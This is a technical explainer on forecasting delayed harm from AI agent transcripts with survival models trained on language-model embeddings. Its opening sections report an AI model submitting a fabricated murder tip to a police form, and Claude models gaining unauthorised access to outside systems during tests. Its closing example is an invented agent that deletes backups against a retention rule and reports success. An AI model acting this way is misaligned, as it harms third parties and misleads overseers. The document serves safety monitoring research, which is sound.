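# Predicting delayed harm from AI transcripts with survival models on language-model embeddings

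## The task: estimating whether and when an AI action leads to harm

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that estimates whether and when an event will happen. Doctors use it to study deaths and relapses, and engineers use it to study machine failures. Both have to learn partly from unfinished cases, such as patients who are still alive and pumps that still run. AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by browsing websites, running code or filling in forms, pose a similar problem because any harm from their actions may take weeks to appear. One way to forecast that harm is to have a language model turn the agent's transcript (the record of its messages, actions, tool calls and their results) into a vector of numbers, and to train a survival model on such vectors. The main alternative is to show the transcript to a language model and ask it how likely harm is.

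No published study appears to have trained a survival model on agent transcripts with delayed, real-world harm as the outcome. The available evidence comes from related work on clinical notes, on the timing of agent failures, and on benchmarks of failure and rule-breaking. How well those findings apply to this task depends largely on what each study was designed to predict.

### One action, several dates

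At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. It wrote that it might have information about a case and described a sighting it had made up. The model had been assigned to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

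Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, a delay the police called "unacceptable". The police had known nothing about the tip until then, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They found it among the spam in the website's tip records, so it had never reached investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, described the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

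A forecaster has to distinguish four times in this case. The action took place on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, and the police 81 days later. Observation ended in early October, when someone last checked what had become of the tip. The time of the harm depends on what counts as harm. If the harm is false information entering a police system, it happened when the model submitted the form. If the harm is a detective spending time on a false lead, it had not happened by October and was very unlikely to happen once the police knew the tip was false.

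Discovery can take much longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests that should have run without an internet connection. The company found three of them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. The scan missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. That set contained the fourth incident, which dated from January. A dataset built from the known incidents at the end of July would have labelled the January run as harmless.

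### Why a yes/no label fails

The simplest approach is to label each past action "harm" or "safe" and train a classifier to predict the label, but this works badly when outcomes arrive late. Suppose an agent takes three actions on the same day. Action A causes harm after 5 days and action B after 50. Action C has caused none by day 60, when the records end.

| Action | What happens | Yes/no label on day 30 | Yes/no label on day 60 | Survival record on day 60 |
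|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Harm on day 5 | Harm | Harm | Event at 5 days |
| B | Harm on day 50 | Safe | Harm | Event at 50 days |
| C | No harm by day 60 | Safe | Safe | No event in 60 days, unknown afterwards |

An analyst who labels the three cases on day 30, and calls every unresolved case safe, finds harm in one of them, or 33%. Labelling the same cases in the same way on day 60 gives 67%. Even 67% may underestimate eventual harm, since C could still lead to harm on day 61. Any error from this method is an underestimate, because waiting longer can change a "safe" label to "harm" but never the reverse.

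Dropping the unresolved cases does not fix this. On day 30, only action A would remain, and the harm rate would be 100%. Dropping B and C also discards the fact that each had gone 30 days without harm.

A survival model keeps that information by counting time at risk. By day 30 the three actions have spent 5, 30 and 30 days at risk. That is one harm in 65 days, or about 1.5% per day. By day 60 the total is 5 + 50 + 60 = 115 days and two harms, or about 1.7% per day. If the daily risk is constant, those rates imply a 60-day risk of roughly 60% and 65%. The estimate rises by about five percentage points between the two dates, while the yes/no figure doubles. Three cases are far too few for a real estimate, and many survival models don't assume a constant daily risk.

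With real agents, the bias would affect some transcripts more than others. The most recent transcripts have had the least time for harm to appear, so the newest version of an agent will tend to look the safest. Slow harms are also mislabeled more often than fast ones, so a classifier trained on those labels will learn to detect fast harms but miss slow ones.

Delayed harm is a realistic worry. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao et al., 2026) describes an agent that sets up a Python project and, to get the code running, changes the version of Python that the operating system relies on. The code runs, but package managers and other services that depended on the old version later break, and the repair may require reinstalling the system. In the paper's other example, an agent cleans up log files, which does no visible damage until an auditor needs them. Anyone who labelled either transcript the same day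 would mark it safe because the harm would not have appeared yet.

A yes/no label is sound if the question is whether harm occurs within 30 days and someone has followed every case for the full 30 days. "Safe" is then the right label for action B. However, the developer must set aside every transcript less than 30 days old, and the resulting model cannot distinguish harm on day 31 from no harm at all.

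### The vocabulary of survival models

In survival analysis, the *hazard* is the probability that the event happens in the current time step, given that it has not happened yet. In continuous time, it is a rate. The *survival function* is the probability that the event has not happened by a given time. The hazard determines the survival function. For example, if the hazard is a constant 1% per day, the probability of going 30 days without the event is 0.99^30, or about 74%.

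*Censoring* means that observation ends before anyone sees the event, as with action C, so the analyst knows only that the event, if it happens at all, happens after the last observation. A *competing event* is one after which the event of interest can no longer occur. In the Philadelphia case, if the event of interest is a detective following the false lead, then the police learning that the tip was false is a competing event. Treating such a case as censored means assuming that harm could still occur, which tends to overstate the risk.

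Censoring accounts for harm that has not happened yet, but not for harm that has happened unnoticed, which is a serious gap for AI agents. A survival dataset compiled on 30 July would have wrongly recorded the January security incident as about six months without an event. A developer can reduce this problem in two ways, though both miss harm that is never found. They can define the event as the *discovery* of harm, which has a reliable date, but the recorded time then partly depends on how hard people were looking. Or they can audit transcripts regularly and record that the harm happened at some point between two audits.

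### A trained model or a prompted judge

The trained approach has two parts. A *text encoder*, a transformer (the type of neural network behind modern language models), converts the transcript into an *embedding*, a vector of numbers that represents the text. A *survival head*, the output layer, turns the embedding into a risk score, a set of hazards or a whole survival curve. Training adjusts the head, and sometimes the encoder too, to fit past cases, using a loss function that accounts for how long each censored case is known to have lasted without harm. The developer can also give the model a *prefix*, the part of a transcript available up to a given step, to forecast harm while the agent is still working.

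Making these estimates requires data on past outcomes, including whether harm followed each transcript, when it occurred, and how long someone watched for it. Severe cases are extremely rare. After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Four events are far too few to train a model on text, so a developer would have to train on milder, more common outcomes and hope that the model also predicts severe ones.

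A *prompted judge* is a language model that receives the transcript, perhaps a list of rules, and a question such as "What is the probability that this action causes harm within 30 days?" It needs no data on past outcomes, so the developer can use it on the first day of a deployment. It can also draw on general knowledge that no incident database holds, such as the fact that operating systems depend on their own copy of Python.

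SafePred, a system built by Chen and colleagues, predicts the consequences of a computer-using agent's action before the agent takes it. A second language model receives the state of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the current plan, a set of safety policies and up to seven recent steps. It predicts what the screen will show next and how the action will affect the task in the longer run, including whether it will create an obstacle that nobody can undo. The model then lists the policies that these consequences would violate, and a fixed rule converts the list into a risk score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the agent receives an explanation and has to propose a different action.

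The judge's score is not a probability and does not indicate when harm would occur. A developer could ask the judge for a probability instead, but nothing in the procedure ensures that harm occurs in 10% of the cases to which the judge assigns a 10% probability. Checking this also requires outcome data, though usually less than training a model on outcomes does.

Both approaches can involve training a model, but they use different data. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model, SafePred-8B, on 1,417 example predictions written by larger language models. It therefore learned to reproduce those models' predictions, without any data on what happened after the actions. The survival models considered here are trained on events and their dates.

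### Four outcomes that studies predict

Studies of agent risk use at least four outcomes. *Task failure* means the agent did not do what the user wanted. A *rule violation* means it broke an instruction or policy. A *harmful-looking response* is one that a human or model rates as dangerous without checking its consequences. *Realised harm* is actual damage to someone or something.

The answer for the false tip differs across almost all of these criteria. There was no task failure, because the model completed the task it had set itself. Whether it violated a rule is debatable, because its instructions did not rule out form submissions, yet Anthropic lists submitting sensitive forms "when it should not have" among the unintended behaviours. Nearly any rater would say an invented witness statement looks harmful, but as far as anyone knows, it did little harm. In the Python example, the model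 also completed its task, and it broke no explicit prohibition. Nothing in the transcript looked alarming, but the machine was broken some time later.

Task failure and rule violations also diverge in benchmark results. Chen and colleagues tested an agent based on GPT-4o, without any added defence, on OS-Harm, a set of tests for agents that operate a computer. The agent complied with the safety policies in 87.0% of tasks and completed 22.0%. On WASP, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in webpages, the same agent complied in 54.8% of tasks and completed 63.1%. A forecaster of task failure would have rated the agent far riskier on OS-Harm, even though it broke the safety policies much more often on WASP.

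The OS-Harm tasks that the study classifies as long-term risks, such as storing passwords in plain text and writing insecure code, bear most directly on delayed harm. The undefended agent complied with policy in 93.2% of them and succeeded in 22.7%. Adding a generic safety prompt raised compliance to 100% and cut success to 2.3%. The percentages imply 44 tasks, so compliance rose by three tasks and success fell by nine. More importantly, a language model judged both compliance and success from the record of the run. The study therefore measured rule violations that can be scored as soon as the agent stops, and did not track whether harm followed, such as someone stealing the passwords.

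In their survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction between outcome metrics, such as task success and catastrophic risk, and process metrics, such as how often an agent violates its constraints. They recommend reporting both, which is sensible because process metrics are available immediately for every run. However, a process metric can stand in for harm only if someone has measured how often those violations lead to harm and how long that takes.

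Without that measurement, we can't assume that evidence about one outcome applies to another. A model that ranks transcripts well by their chance of a rule violation may still rank them badly by their chance of harm, because many violations cause no harm and some harm occurs without a violation. Its probabilities are even less likely to be accurate for harm. The undefended agent violated policy in 13% of OS-Harm tasks, which researchers had designed to provoke misbehaviour, whereas Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found four serious intrusions. These figures come from different systems and settings and count different events, so they can't be used to convert one probability into the other. They do give some idea of how far off a developer could be in treating a probability learned from the benchmark as the chance of a serious incident.

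## Survival output layers: the mathematics and a worked example

The survival head turns z, a text encoder's embedding of a transcript, into a forecast of the outcome the developer has chosen. Most heads multiply z by learned weights. Depending on the head, the result represents a relative risk, a hazard for each month, a probability for each month, or a factor that stretches the time scale. The studies that compare heads use data from hospital patients or simulations, so they can show how a head performs with censoring or small batches, but not how accurately it would forecast harm from an agent.

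### The Cox model

In the Cox proportional hazards model, the hazard at time t for a transcript with embedding z is

h(t | z) = h₀(t) × exp(w·z)

Here w·z is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries. The baseline hazard h₀(t) is the same for every transcript and can take any shape. If one transcript's w·z is 0.69 higher than another's, its hazard is about twice as high, since exp(0.69) ≈ 2.

Training does not require the baseline. Each time an action causes harm, the *partial likelihood* uses the probability that it was this action, given that one action in the risk set caused harm at that moment. The risk set is every action still at risk just then. The probability is a fraction with the baseline in both the numerator and the denominator, so the baseline cancels.

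In the earlier example, action A caused harm on day 5, B caused harm on day 50, and C had caused none by day 60. Suppose the model gives them relative risks, exp(w·z), of 3, 2 and 1. On day 5 all three are at risk, so the term for A is 3/(3 + 2 + 1) = 1/2. On day 50 only B and C remain, so the term for B is 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3. The partial likelihood is the product, 1/3, and the loss is its negative logarithm, about 1.10. C is censored, so it has no term of its own, but a Cox model still learns from it because its risk is in both denominators and lowering that risk reduces the loss.

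A second step converts the relative risks into probabilities. *Time-to-Event Prediction with Neural Networks and Cox Regression* (Kvamme, Borgan and Scheel, 2019) describes this step alongside its own extensions of the Cox model. The Breslow estimator computes the cumulative baseline hazard as a running sum. At each harm, it adds 1 divided by the total relative risk of the risk set. In the example, the sum reaches 1/6 + 1/3 = 0.5 by day 60. The probability of surviving to day 60 is exp(−0.5 × relative risk), so the 60-day risk is about 39% for C and 78% for A.

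The Cox model's main assumption is that the ratio between two transcripts' hazards never changes over time. This is doubtful for agents. An action that breaks a running service will probably do its damage within hours or not at all, whereas a password stored in plain text may do none for months. The first hazard starts higher and should end lower, but a Cox model doesn't allow the two hazards to cross. Replacing w·z with a deep neural network doesn't remove this restriction. Kvamme and colleagues removed it in a variant called Cox-Time by making time an input to the network, which makes predictions much slower.

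### Why small batches matter for Cox

The denominator of each Cox term sums over every transcript still at risk, which can be most of the dataset. A developer who fine-tunes a text encoder on long transcripts can fit only a few in memory at once, and has to build the risk set from that batch. If a batch contains A and B but not C, the term for A changes from 3/6 to 3/5. The term for B becomes 2/2 = 1 whatever its score, so the harm that B caused contributes nothing to the gradient.

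Cox models can be trained in small batches despite this dependence on other cases. Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Mini-batch Estimation for Deep Cox Models*, proved that if the Cox model holds, the expected small-batch loss has its minimum at the true risk function for any batch size of two or more. Gensheimer and Narasimhan (2018) were therefore too strict when they argued in *A Scalable Discrete-Time Survival Model for Neural Networks* that the dependence rules out small batches. Small batches do make the estimates less precise, though in the linear case this effect becomes negligible as batches grow. Redrawing the batches at random also works better than reusing a fixed set, because cases in different fixed batches are never compared.

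Zeng and colleagues also trained a Cox network on eye photographs to predict the progression of macular degeneration. A batch of 256 needed 26.9 GB of memory, and processing all 7,087 training images at once was infeasible. Their final model used batches of 32 and reached a C-index of 0.85.

Rare events make the problem worse. If one transcript in 1,000 leads to harm and each batch holds eight, about 99.2% of batches contain no harmful case, and their Cox loss is zero. One remedy, from Kvamme and colleagues, is to start from the harmful cases and draw one comparison case for each from its risk set. *CenTime* (2023) describes another, which is to keep a memory bank of risk scores from earlier batches. The simplest remedy is to keep the encoder frozen. The embeddings of 100,000 transcripts, at 1,024 numbers each, take up about 0.4 GB, so the developer can compute them once and train the head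 on the full risk sets.

### Discrete-time hazards

A discrete-time head divides the follow-up into intervals, such as months, and gives each its own hazard:

hₖ = sigmoid(wₖ·z + bₖ)

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. To get through month k without harm, an action has to get through every month up to and including k, so the survival function is a product:

Sₖ = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₖ)

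Suppose the head gives an action hazards of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.02 over four months.

| Month | Hazard | Survival to end of month | Probability that harm falls in this month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.960 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.912 | 0.048 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.894 | 0.018 |

The last column is the hazard multiplied by survival to the end of the previous month. For month three, that is 0.960 × 0.05 = 0.048. The four probabilities add up to 0.106, so the four-month risk is 10.6%, which is also 1 − 0.894.

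The likelihood follows from the same reasoning. An action that causes harm in month k has got through k − 1 months and then failed, which has probability Sₖ₋₁ × hₖ. For an action that someone followed for k months without seeing harm, the probability is Sₖ. The loss is the negative logarithm of whichever applies:

- Harm in month three: −log(0.99 × 0.97 × 0.05) ≈ 3.04
- Censored after month two: −log(0.99 × 0.97) ≈ 0.04

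The first loss is large because the model gave a 4.8% probability to what happened. The second is small because the model gave a high probability to two months without harm. Months after the censoring date don't enter the loss, so predicting harm in month three adds no penalty for a case followed only through month two.

*Continuous and Discrete-Time Survival Prediction with Neural Networks* (Kvamme and Borgan, 2019) shows that this loss equals a yes/no classification loss, summed over the months in which each case was at risk. The action that caused harm in month three becomes three training examples, labelled no, no and yes. The gradient on the input to each sigmoid is the predicted hazard minus the label, where no is 0 and yes is 1. It is 0.01 and 0.03 in the first two months, which lowers those hazards slightly, and 0.05 − 1 = −0.95 in the third, which raises that hazard sharply. Each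 case's loss depends only on that case, so the developer can use any batch size without changing the objective.

This and the other standard likelihoods require that the end of observation carry no information about the risk of harm beyond what z already contains. If a company stops monitoring customers whose systems look healthy, the remaining cases are riskier than the ones that left, and the model will overestimate risk. It will underestimate risk if customers leave because an agent has begun to cause trouble.

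The developer also has to choose the intervals. Kvamme and Borgan simulated training sets of 3,000 to 50,000 cases with 37% censoring and found that coarser grids worked better on the smaller sets because coarser grids need fewer weights. Setting the boundaries so that the survival curve drops by the same amount in each interval worked slightly better than making the intervals equally long. Gensheimer and Narasimhan mostly used 15 to 40 intervals, wider at later times, and reported that the exact boundaries made little difference.

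*Survival stacking* (2021) explains that when a case leaves partway through an interval, counting the whole interval as survived can overestimate survival, while leaving the interval out underestimates it. Suppose observation ends on day 20 of month three. Gensheimer and Narasimhan count the month as survived because the case lasted more than half of it, which gives a loss of 0.09. Kvamme and Borgan move the censoring time back to the end of month two, which gives a loss of 0.04.

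*ChronoSurv* (Miccinilli and Di Piazza, 2026) trained a head of this type on embeddings for 1,289 patients with head and neck cancer. A frozen language model encoded any available surgical reports, and a trained network combined these encodings with images and clinical data. The paper used 100 intervals and batches of only eight patients.

### Hazards that follow the record

The head above makes one forecast from one embedding. *Dynamic Survival Transformers for Causal Inference with Electronic Health Records* (Chatha, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presents a transformer that updates the hazard as a record grows. It combines fixed facts about a patient with hourly measurements. A mask prevents each hour's representation from drawing on later hours, and a sigmoid layer gives that hour's probability of survival. An agent's transcript also grows step by step, so the same design could produce a hazard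 after every tool call.

Such a hazard covers only the next step. To forecast harm three weeks after a run ends, the developer needs a separate set of future hazards, computed from the complete transcript.

The loss in the Dynamic Survival Transformer also differs from the standard likelihood. For a case with an observed event, it compares the predicted survival probability with the outcome at every time step, including those after the event. A censored case contributes only up to its censoring time. At late time steps, the loss therefore still includes cases with early events but not cases that were censored early. When censoring is heavy, this raises the estimated risk, much as deleting unresolved actions did in the earlier example. A second loss term penalises predicted survival times earlier than the censoring time and may offset some of this increase.

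Chatha and colleagues tested the model on 30,323 intensive-care stays with simulated infections, 39% of them censored. Its average error in predicted survival time was 11.19 hours, compared with 11.42 for a transformer without the hourly measurements and 16.04 for a Cox model. Following the hourly measurements therefore accounted for only 0.23 hours of the 4.85-hour improvement over Cox.

### Probabilities over time bins

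DeepHit, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, predicts the last column of the table directly. A softmax function turns the network's outputs into one probability for each time bin, and these add up to 1. For the example action, they would be 0.010, 0.030, 0.048 and 0.018 for months one to four, and 0.894 for "later than month four, or never". Harm in month three gives a loss of −log(0.048) ≈ 3.04. Censoring after month two gives −log(0.048 + 0.018 + 0.894) ≈ 0.04. These losses match the earlier ones because the two heads describe the same distribution.

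Kvamme and Borgan added the fifth category, survival past the last bin, to their version of DeepHit. The original had no such category. Without it, the four monthly probabilities would have to add up to 1, and the model would predict that every action was certain to cause harm within four months.

DeepHit adds a ranking term to the likelihood. *Tackling Small Sample Survival Analysis via Transfer Learning* (2025) gives the version for a single event. For every pair in which case i has its event before case j's recorded time, the term is

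exp((risk of j − risk of i) / σ)

where both risks are the predicted probabilities of an event by the time of i's event, and σ sets how sharply the penalty grows. Suppose σ is 0.1 and case i is the example action, which caused harm in month three with a predicted three-month risk of 8.8%. If the model gave case j a risk of 2%, the term is about 0.51. If it gave j 20%, which is the wrong order, the term is about 3.07.

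The ranking term keeps shrinking as the gap between the predicted risks widens, even when their order is already right. If the true risks are 8.8% and 2%, predictions of 40% and 0% would reduce it to 0.02. The likelihood term penalizes such exaggeration, so the result depends on how the developer weights the two terms. Kvamme and Borgan note that DeepHit ranked cases very well in earlier experiments, but its survival estimates were poorly calibrated. Good ranking isn't guaranteed either, since on the head and neck cancer data, Miccinilli and Di Piazza found a C-index of 0.619 for DeepHit, 0.652 for an ordinary Cox model and 0.674 for a neural Cox model, with standard deviations of about 0.03 across test folds.

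*CenTime* also objects that softmax treats months three and four as unrelated categories, and that a bin with no events in the training data may receive a probability near zero and then stop updating. A discrete-time hazard head with separate weights for each month has much the same weakness, because training pushes the hazard towards zero in any month without observed harm. In Kvamme and Borgan's simulations, hazard heads did slightly better than bin-probability heads, but the size of the training set and the number of intervals mattered much more.

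### Piecewise-exponential and accelerated-failure-time heads

A piecewise-exponential head also divides time into intervals, but it predicts a constant rate of harm within each one. Survival is exp(−accumulated rate), so a monthly hazard of 0.05 corresponds to a rate of −log(0.95) ≈ 0.051 per month. This head can handle cases that leave observation at any moment. If observation ends on day 20 of month three, the case contributes two-thirds of that month's rate, and its loss is 0.041 + (2/3 × 0.051) ≈ 0.07. This falls between the 0.04 and 0.09 that the two rounding rules gave. In Kvamme and Borgan's simulations, their version, PC-Hazard, did better than the discrete-time head when there were only five intervals, but the discrete-time head was less sensitive to the choice of grid.

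An accelerated-failure-time head treats the embedding as something that speeds up or slows down the clock:

log T = w·z + b + noise

T is the time to harm, and the developer chooses the distribution of the noise. If w·z + b is 0.69 higher for one action than for another, the first action takes twice as long to reach any given risk of harm. For example, if the second action reaches a 10% risk in four months, the first reaches it in eight. As usual, the likelihood uses the probability density at the event time for observed harm and the survival probability at the censoring time for censored cases.

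This head needs few weights and can forecast any date, but its long-range forecasts depend on the chosen shape. The simplest shape is the exponential, which has a constant rate. Fitted to the example's four-month risk of 10.6%, it gives a rate of 2.8% per month, with no peak in month three. It also implies a 12-month risk of 29%, harm from half of such actions in just over two years, and harm from all of them eventually, none of which can be checked with four months of data.

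### Competing events and the meaning of "safe"

The calculations so far assume that only harm can end an action's time at risk. In practice, a competing event can also end it, such as someone reversing the action, deleting the affected system or changing a leaked password.

Finishing a run safely is a competing event when the outcome is a rule violation during the run, because no violation can follow. When the outcome is delayed harm, as in the earlier Python example, the harm can still occur after the run ends, so finishing safely doesn't count as a competing event.

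With two possible endings, the head predicts two hazards for each month: hₖ for harm and rₖ for safe resolution. A softmax over "harm", "resolution" and "neither" keeps their sum below 1. An action remains open only if neither has happened:

Sₖ = (1 − h₁ − r₁) × … × (1 − hₖ − rₖ)

The probability of harm in month k is the probability that the action is still open at the start of the month, multiplied by the harm hazard. Adding these up gives the *cumulative incidence* of harm:

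Fₖ = S₀h₁ + S₁h₂ + … + Sₖ₋₁hₖ, with S₀ = 1

A case's training likelihood is Sₖ₋₁hₖ if harm occurs in month k, Sₖ₋₁rₖ if the case resolves in month k, and Sₖ if it is still open when observation ends after month k.

Suppose the harm hazards remain 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.02, and people safely reverse 30% of open actions each month. Starting from 10,000 actions, and rounding to whole numbers, the outcomes are:

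| Month | Open at start | Harm | Safely reversed | Open at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 3,000 | 6,900 |
| 2 | 6,900 | 207 | 2,070 | 4,623 |
| 3 | 4,623 | 231 | 1,387 | 3,005 |
| 4 | 3,005 | 60 | 901 | 2,043 |

Harm follows 598 actions, or 6.0%. Recording the reversed actions as censored and applying the single-event formula gives 10.6% again, about 1.8 times the true figure. That formula assumes the reversed actions could still cause harm at the same rate as those that stayed open. It therefore estimates how much harm would have followed if nobody had reversed any actions, provided that people chose which ones to reverse without regard to hidden differences in risk.

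Coding reversals as censored is acceptable for estimating the harm hazards. In month two, the hazard is 3% (207 harms among 6,900 open actions) whether or not reversals are coded as censored. But it is a mistake to convert the harm hazards into a probability of harm without using the reversal hazards too. *ATLAS* (Nissen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the same warning about drawing a separate survival curve for each cause of death.

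Medical datasets have this problem too. In *SurvBench*, Mesinovic and Zhu (2025) prepared emergency-department records for predicting three kinds of admission. They coded patients who went home as censored, although going home ends the visit just as admission does. Only 40.6% of training visits ended in one of the three kinds of admission. Mesinovic and Zhu acknowledge that the resulting curves apply to patients who remain at risk of admission, and are not absolute probabilities for everyone who arrives.

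DeepHit handles competing events with one softmax over every combination of event type and time bin. The cumulative incidence of harm by a given time is then the sum of the harm probabilities in the bins up to that time, and the ranking term in the loss compares these sums separately for each event type, as *Deep Kernel Aalen-Johansen Estimator* (2025) describes.

*SurvTRACE* (Wang and Sun, 2022) uses piecewise-constant hazards instead. Its transformer encodes each item in a patient's record, such as age or tumour type, as a vector, and attention layers combine the vectors into one representation. A separate sub-network for each type of event then predicts that event's hazards. For agent transcripts, a text encoder could replace the patient-record transformer.

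SurvTRACE also gives extra weight to rare events. In its largest dataset, 18.4% of about 477,000 patients had the breast cancer event and 4.5% the heart disease event. Extra weight can help a model learn from rare events, but it can also inflate their predicted probabilities, so a developer would have to check those against observed frequencies. Kvamme and Borgan are a better source for the loss formula than *SurvTRACE*, which prints exp(−hazard) for the intervals a case survived, where the derivation requires the hazard itself.

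### "Never" and "not yet"

Most agent actions will never cause serious harm, even if nobody reverses them. Chen (2024), in *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes*, makes the general point that a censored case may have features that explain why its event has not happened yet, or why it never will. A *cure model* separates the two. The name comes from medicine, where some patients are cured and will never relapse. If c is the probability that an action can never cause harm, then

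S(t) = c + (1 − c) × Sᵤ(t)

where Sᵤ is the survival function for the actions that will cause harm at some point. One output of the head predicts c from the embedding, and the others predict the timing. Observed harm at time t contributes (1 − c) × fᵤ(t) to the likelihood, where fᵤ is the probability of harm at that time among the harmful actions. A case censored at t contributes S(t), since it may be of either kind.

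Short follow-up can't determine c. In the example without competing events, 10.6% of actions cause harm within four months. If c = 0, every action will eventually cause harm, and 10.6% have done so already. If c = 0.85, only 15% can ever cause harm, and 71% of those have already done so, since 0.106/0.15 ≈ 0.71. With suitable timing for the harmful actions, both values of c give the same probability of harm in each of the four months. Every observed or censored case then has the same likelihood under both, so more transcripts wouldn't help as long as follow-up stops at four months.

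A developer can get an answer by assuming a particular shape for Sᵤ, but the answer then comes mostly from the assumption. A survival curve that stays flat for a long time while many cases remain under observation is better evidence, though even a flat curve may be misleading if people have stopped looking for harm. Recording safe resolutions also helps, because each one changes an action's status from "no harm yet" to "will never cause harm" without any modelling.

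Without such evidence, the developer can leave the question open by using a discrete-time head or a DeepHit-style head with a final category that groups "later" and "never" together. Either head can give a four-month risk without implying anything about month 40.

### Learning from pairs

Some uses need only a ranking, such as choosing which 50 transcripts a person should review today. A model can learn a ranking directly from pairs of actions. A pair is usable when one action caused harm and the other was still under observation, without harm, at that time. A and C form a usable pair. So do B and C, because B caused harm on day 50 and C was still harmless on day 60. If observation of C had ended on day 30, the pair of B and C would be unusable, because we wouldn't know whether C stayed harmless longer than B. Two censored cases never form a usable pair.

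For a pair in which i caused harm first, a common loss is

log(1 + exp(gⱼ − gᵢ))

where g is the risk score that the model gives each transcript. Equal scores give a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, and the loss approaches zero as i's score rises above j's. This is the same loss that Kvamme and colleagues obtained by comparing each event with a single case from its risk set. The resemblance to Cox is no coincidence. Zeng and colleagues point out that the Cox partial likelihood is itself a ranking model, one that compares each event with a whole group at once.

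Counting pairs can make a dataset look larger than it is. Ten harmful transcripts among 10,000 yield 99,945 usable pairs if the others all have longer follow-up, but every pair involves at least one of the same ten harms. The scores also have no fixed scale, so the developer can't convert them to probabilities without estimating a baseline or calibrating them on further outcome data.

### Choosing a head for rare, delayed harm

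| Head | What it predicts | What it assumes or needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cox | Relative risk, and probabilities after estimating a baseline | Risk ratios stay constant over time; training needs large risk sets or sampled comparisons |
| Discrete-time hazards | A hazard for each interval | Intervals suit the data; separate weights for each interval need many events |
| DeepHit-style | A probability for each interval | A category for "later or never"; the ranking term may distort probabilities |
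| Piecewise-exponential | A rate for each interval | The rate is constant within an interval |
| Accelerated failure time | A full distribution of event times | The embedding stretches or compresses one fixed shape |
| Cure model | The chance of "never", and timing for the rest | Follow-up long enough to show a plateau |
| Pairwise ranking | An order | Enough harmful cases to compare; no probabilities |

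Nissen and colleagues simulated patients whose true survival curves they could calculate, which makes their results a useful test of these assumptions. Each of their two experiments had 40,000 training patients. In the first, the rules governing death changed abruptly towards the end of follow-up. For forecasts made at the start, a DeepHit-style model missed the true survival curve by 0.9 percentage points on average, a neural Weibull model (which assumes a smooth, fixed family of curves) by 2.4, and a Cox model by 3.9. The second experiment had no such change, and the Weibull model did best, with an error of 1.6 points, against 2.3 for the DeepHit-style model and 5.4 for Cox. The models differed in more than their heads, so the results don't isolate the effect of any one assumption. They suggest, though, that a flexible head is most useful when the timing of harm is irregular and there are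 enough events to learn that timing.

A developer forecasting agent harm will probably have few events, at irregular times. With 1,024-number embeddings and 12 monthly intervals, a flexible discrete-time head has a separate set of weights for each month, for a total of 12,300 including one bias per month. That is too many to estimate from 50 harms. Gensheimer and Narasimhan describe a restricted version for small datasets in which each month has its own baseline hazard but all months share one set of weights for the embedding. This version has 1,036 weights, which is still a lot for 50 events, so the developer would also need to compress the embeddings or penalise large weights.

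This restricted discrete-time head, with a few wide intervals, is a sensible starting point. It gives probabilities, works with any batch size and extends easily to safe resolutions. It reintroduces a form of the proportional-hazards assumption, but the developer can relax this by giving early and late months separate weights once there are enough harms in both. A Cox head is a reasonable alternative if the encoder stays frozen and the main use is ranking. Accelerated-failure-time and cure models are attractive for their long-range forecasts, but they are harder to justify early in a deployment because those forecasts depend on the part of the curve nobody has observed yet.

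## Turning transcripts into model inputs

Every survival head takes an embedding as input, so a developer must first turn each agent's log into embeddings and training rows. An invented run illustrates the choices this requires. On 2 March, a company asks an agent to repair its nightly backup. The agent takes ten steps in 14 minutes and reports success. On 25 March, the finance team needs a file from the 10 February backup, but nobody can restore it because the agent deleted that backup in step 5.

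### From raw log to steps

Agent logs usually arrive as a series of messages. In the format described in *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of unsafe agent behaviour, a system message describes the task and the tools, and a user message gives instructions. Each agent message then contains a thought and an action, and environment messages contain the results. The action is a piece of structured text with the tool's name and its arguments. A parser matches each action to its result and records whether the call succeeded. For the backup run, it produces the following (tokens are the word fragments that language models process):

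| Step | Action | Arguments | Result | Status | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List files | Backup folder | 41 nightly backups | OK | 620 |
| 2 | Run script | Backup | Not enough disk space | Error | 90 |
| 3 | Check disk | Backup folder | 98% full | OK | 70 |
| 4 | Read file | Backup settings | Includes "keep for 60 days" | OK | 350 |
| 5 | Delete files | Backups older than 7 days | Names of 34 deleted files | OK | 480 |
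| 6 | Run script | Backup | Cannot read key file | Error | 110 |
| 7 | Change permissions | Key file | Changed | OK | 60 |
| 8 | Run script | Backup | Backup complete | OK | 130 |
| 9 | Check disk | Backup folder | 19% full | OK | 70 |
| 10 | Report to user | "The backup works again" | None | OK | 120 |

The status column records only whether a command ran, so it marks the harmful deletion "OK" and two harmless attempts "Error". Dropping the results would lose the 60-day rule, which appears only in the result of step 4. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) dropped results to keep a monitor lightweight, giving it the agent's reasoning and actions but not the contents of the screen. That is reasonable for their purpose of detecting when an agent is stuck and repeating itself.

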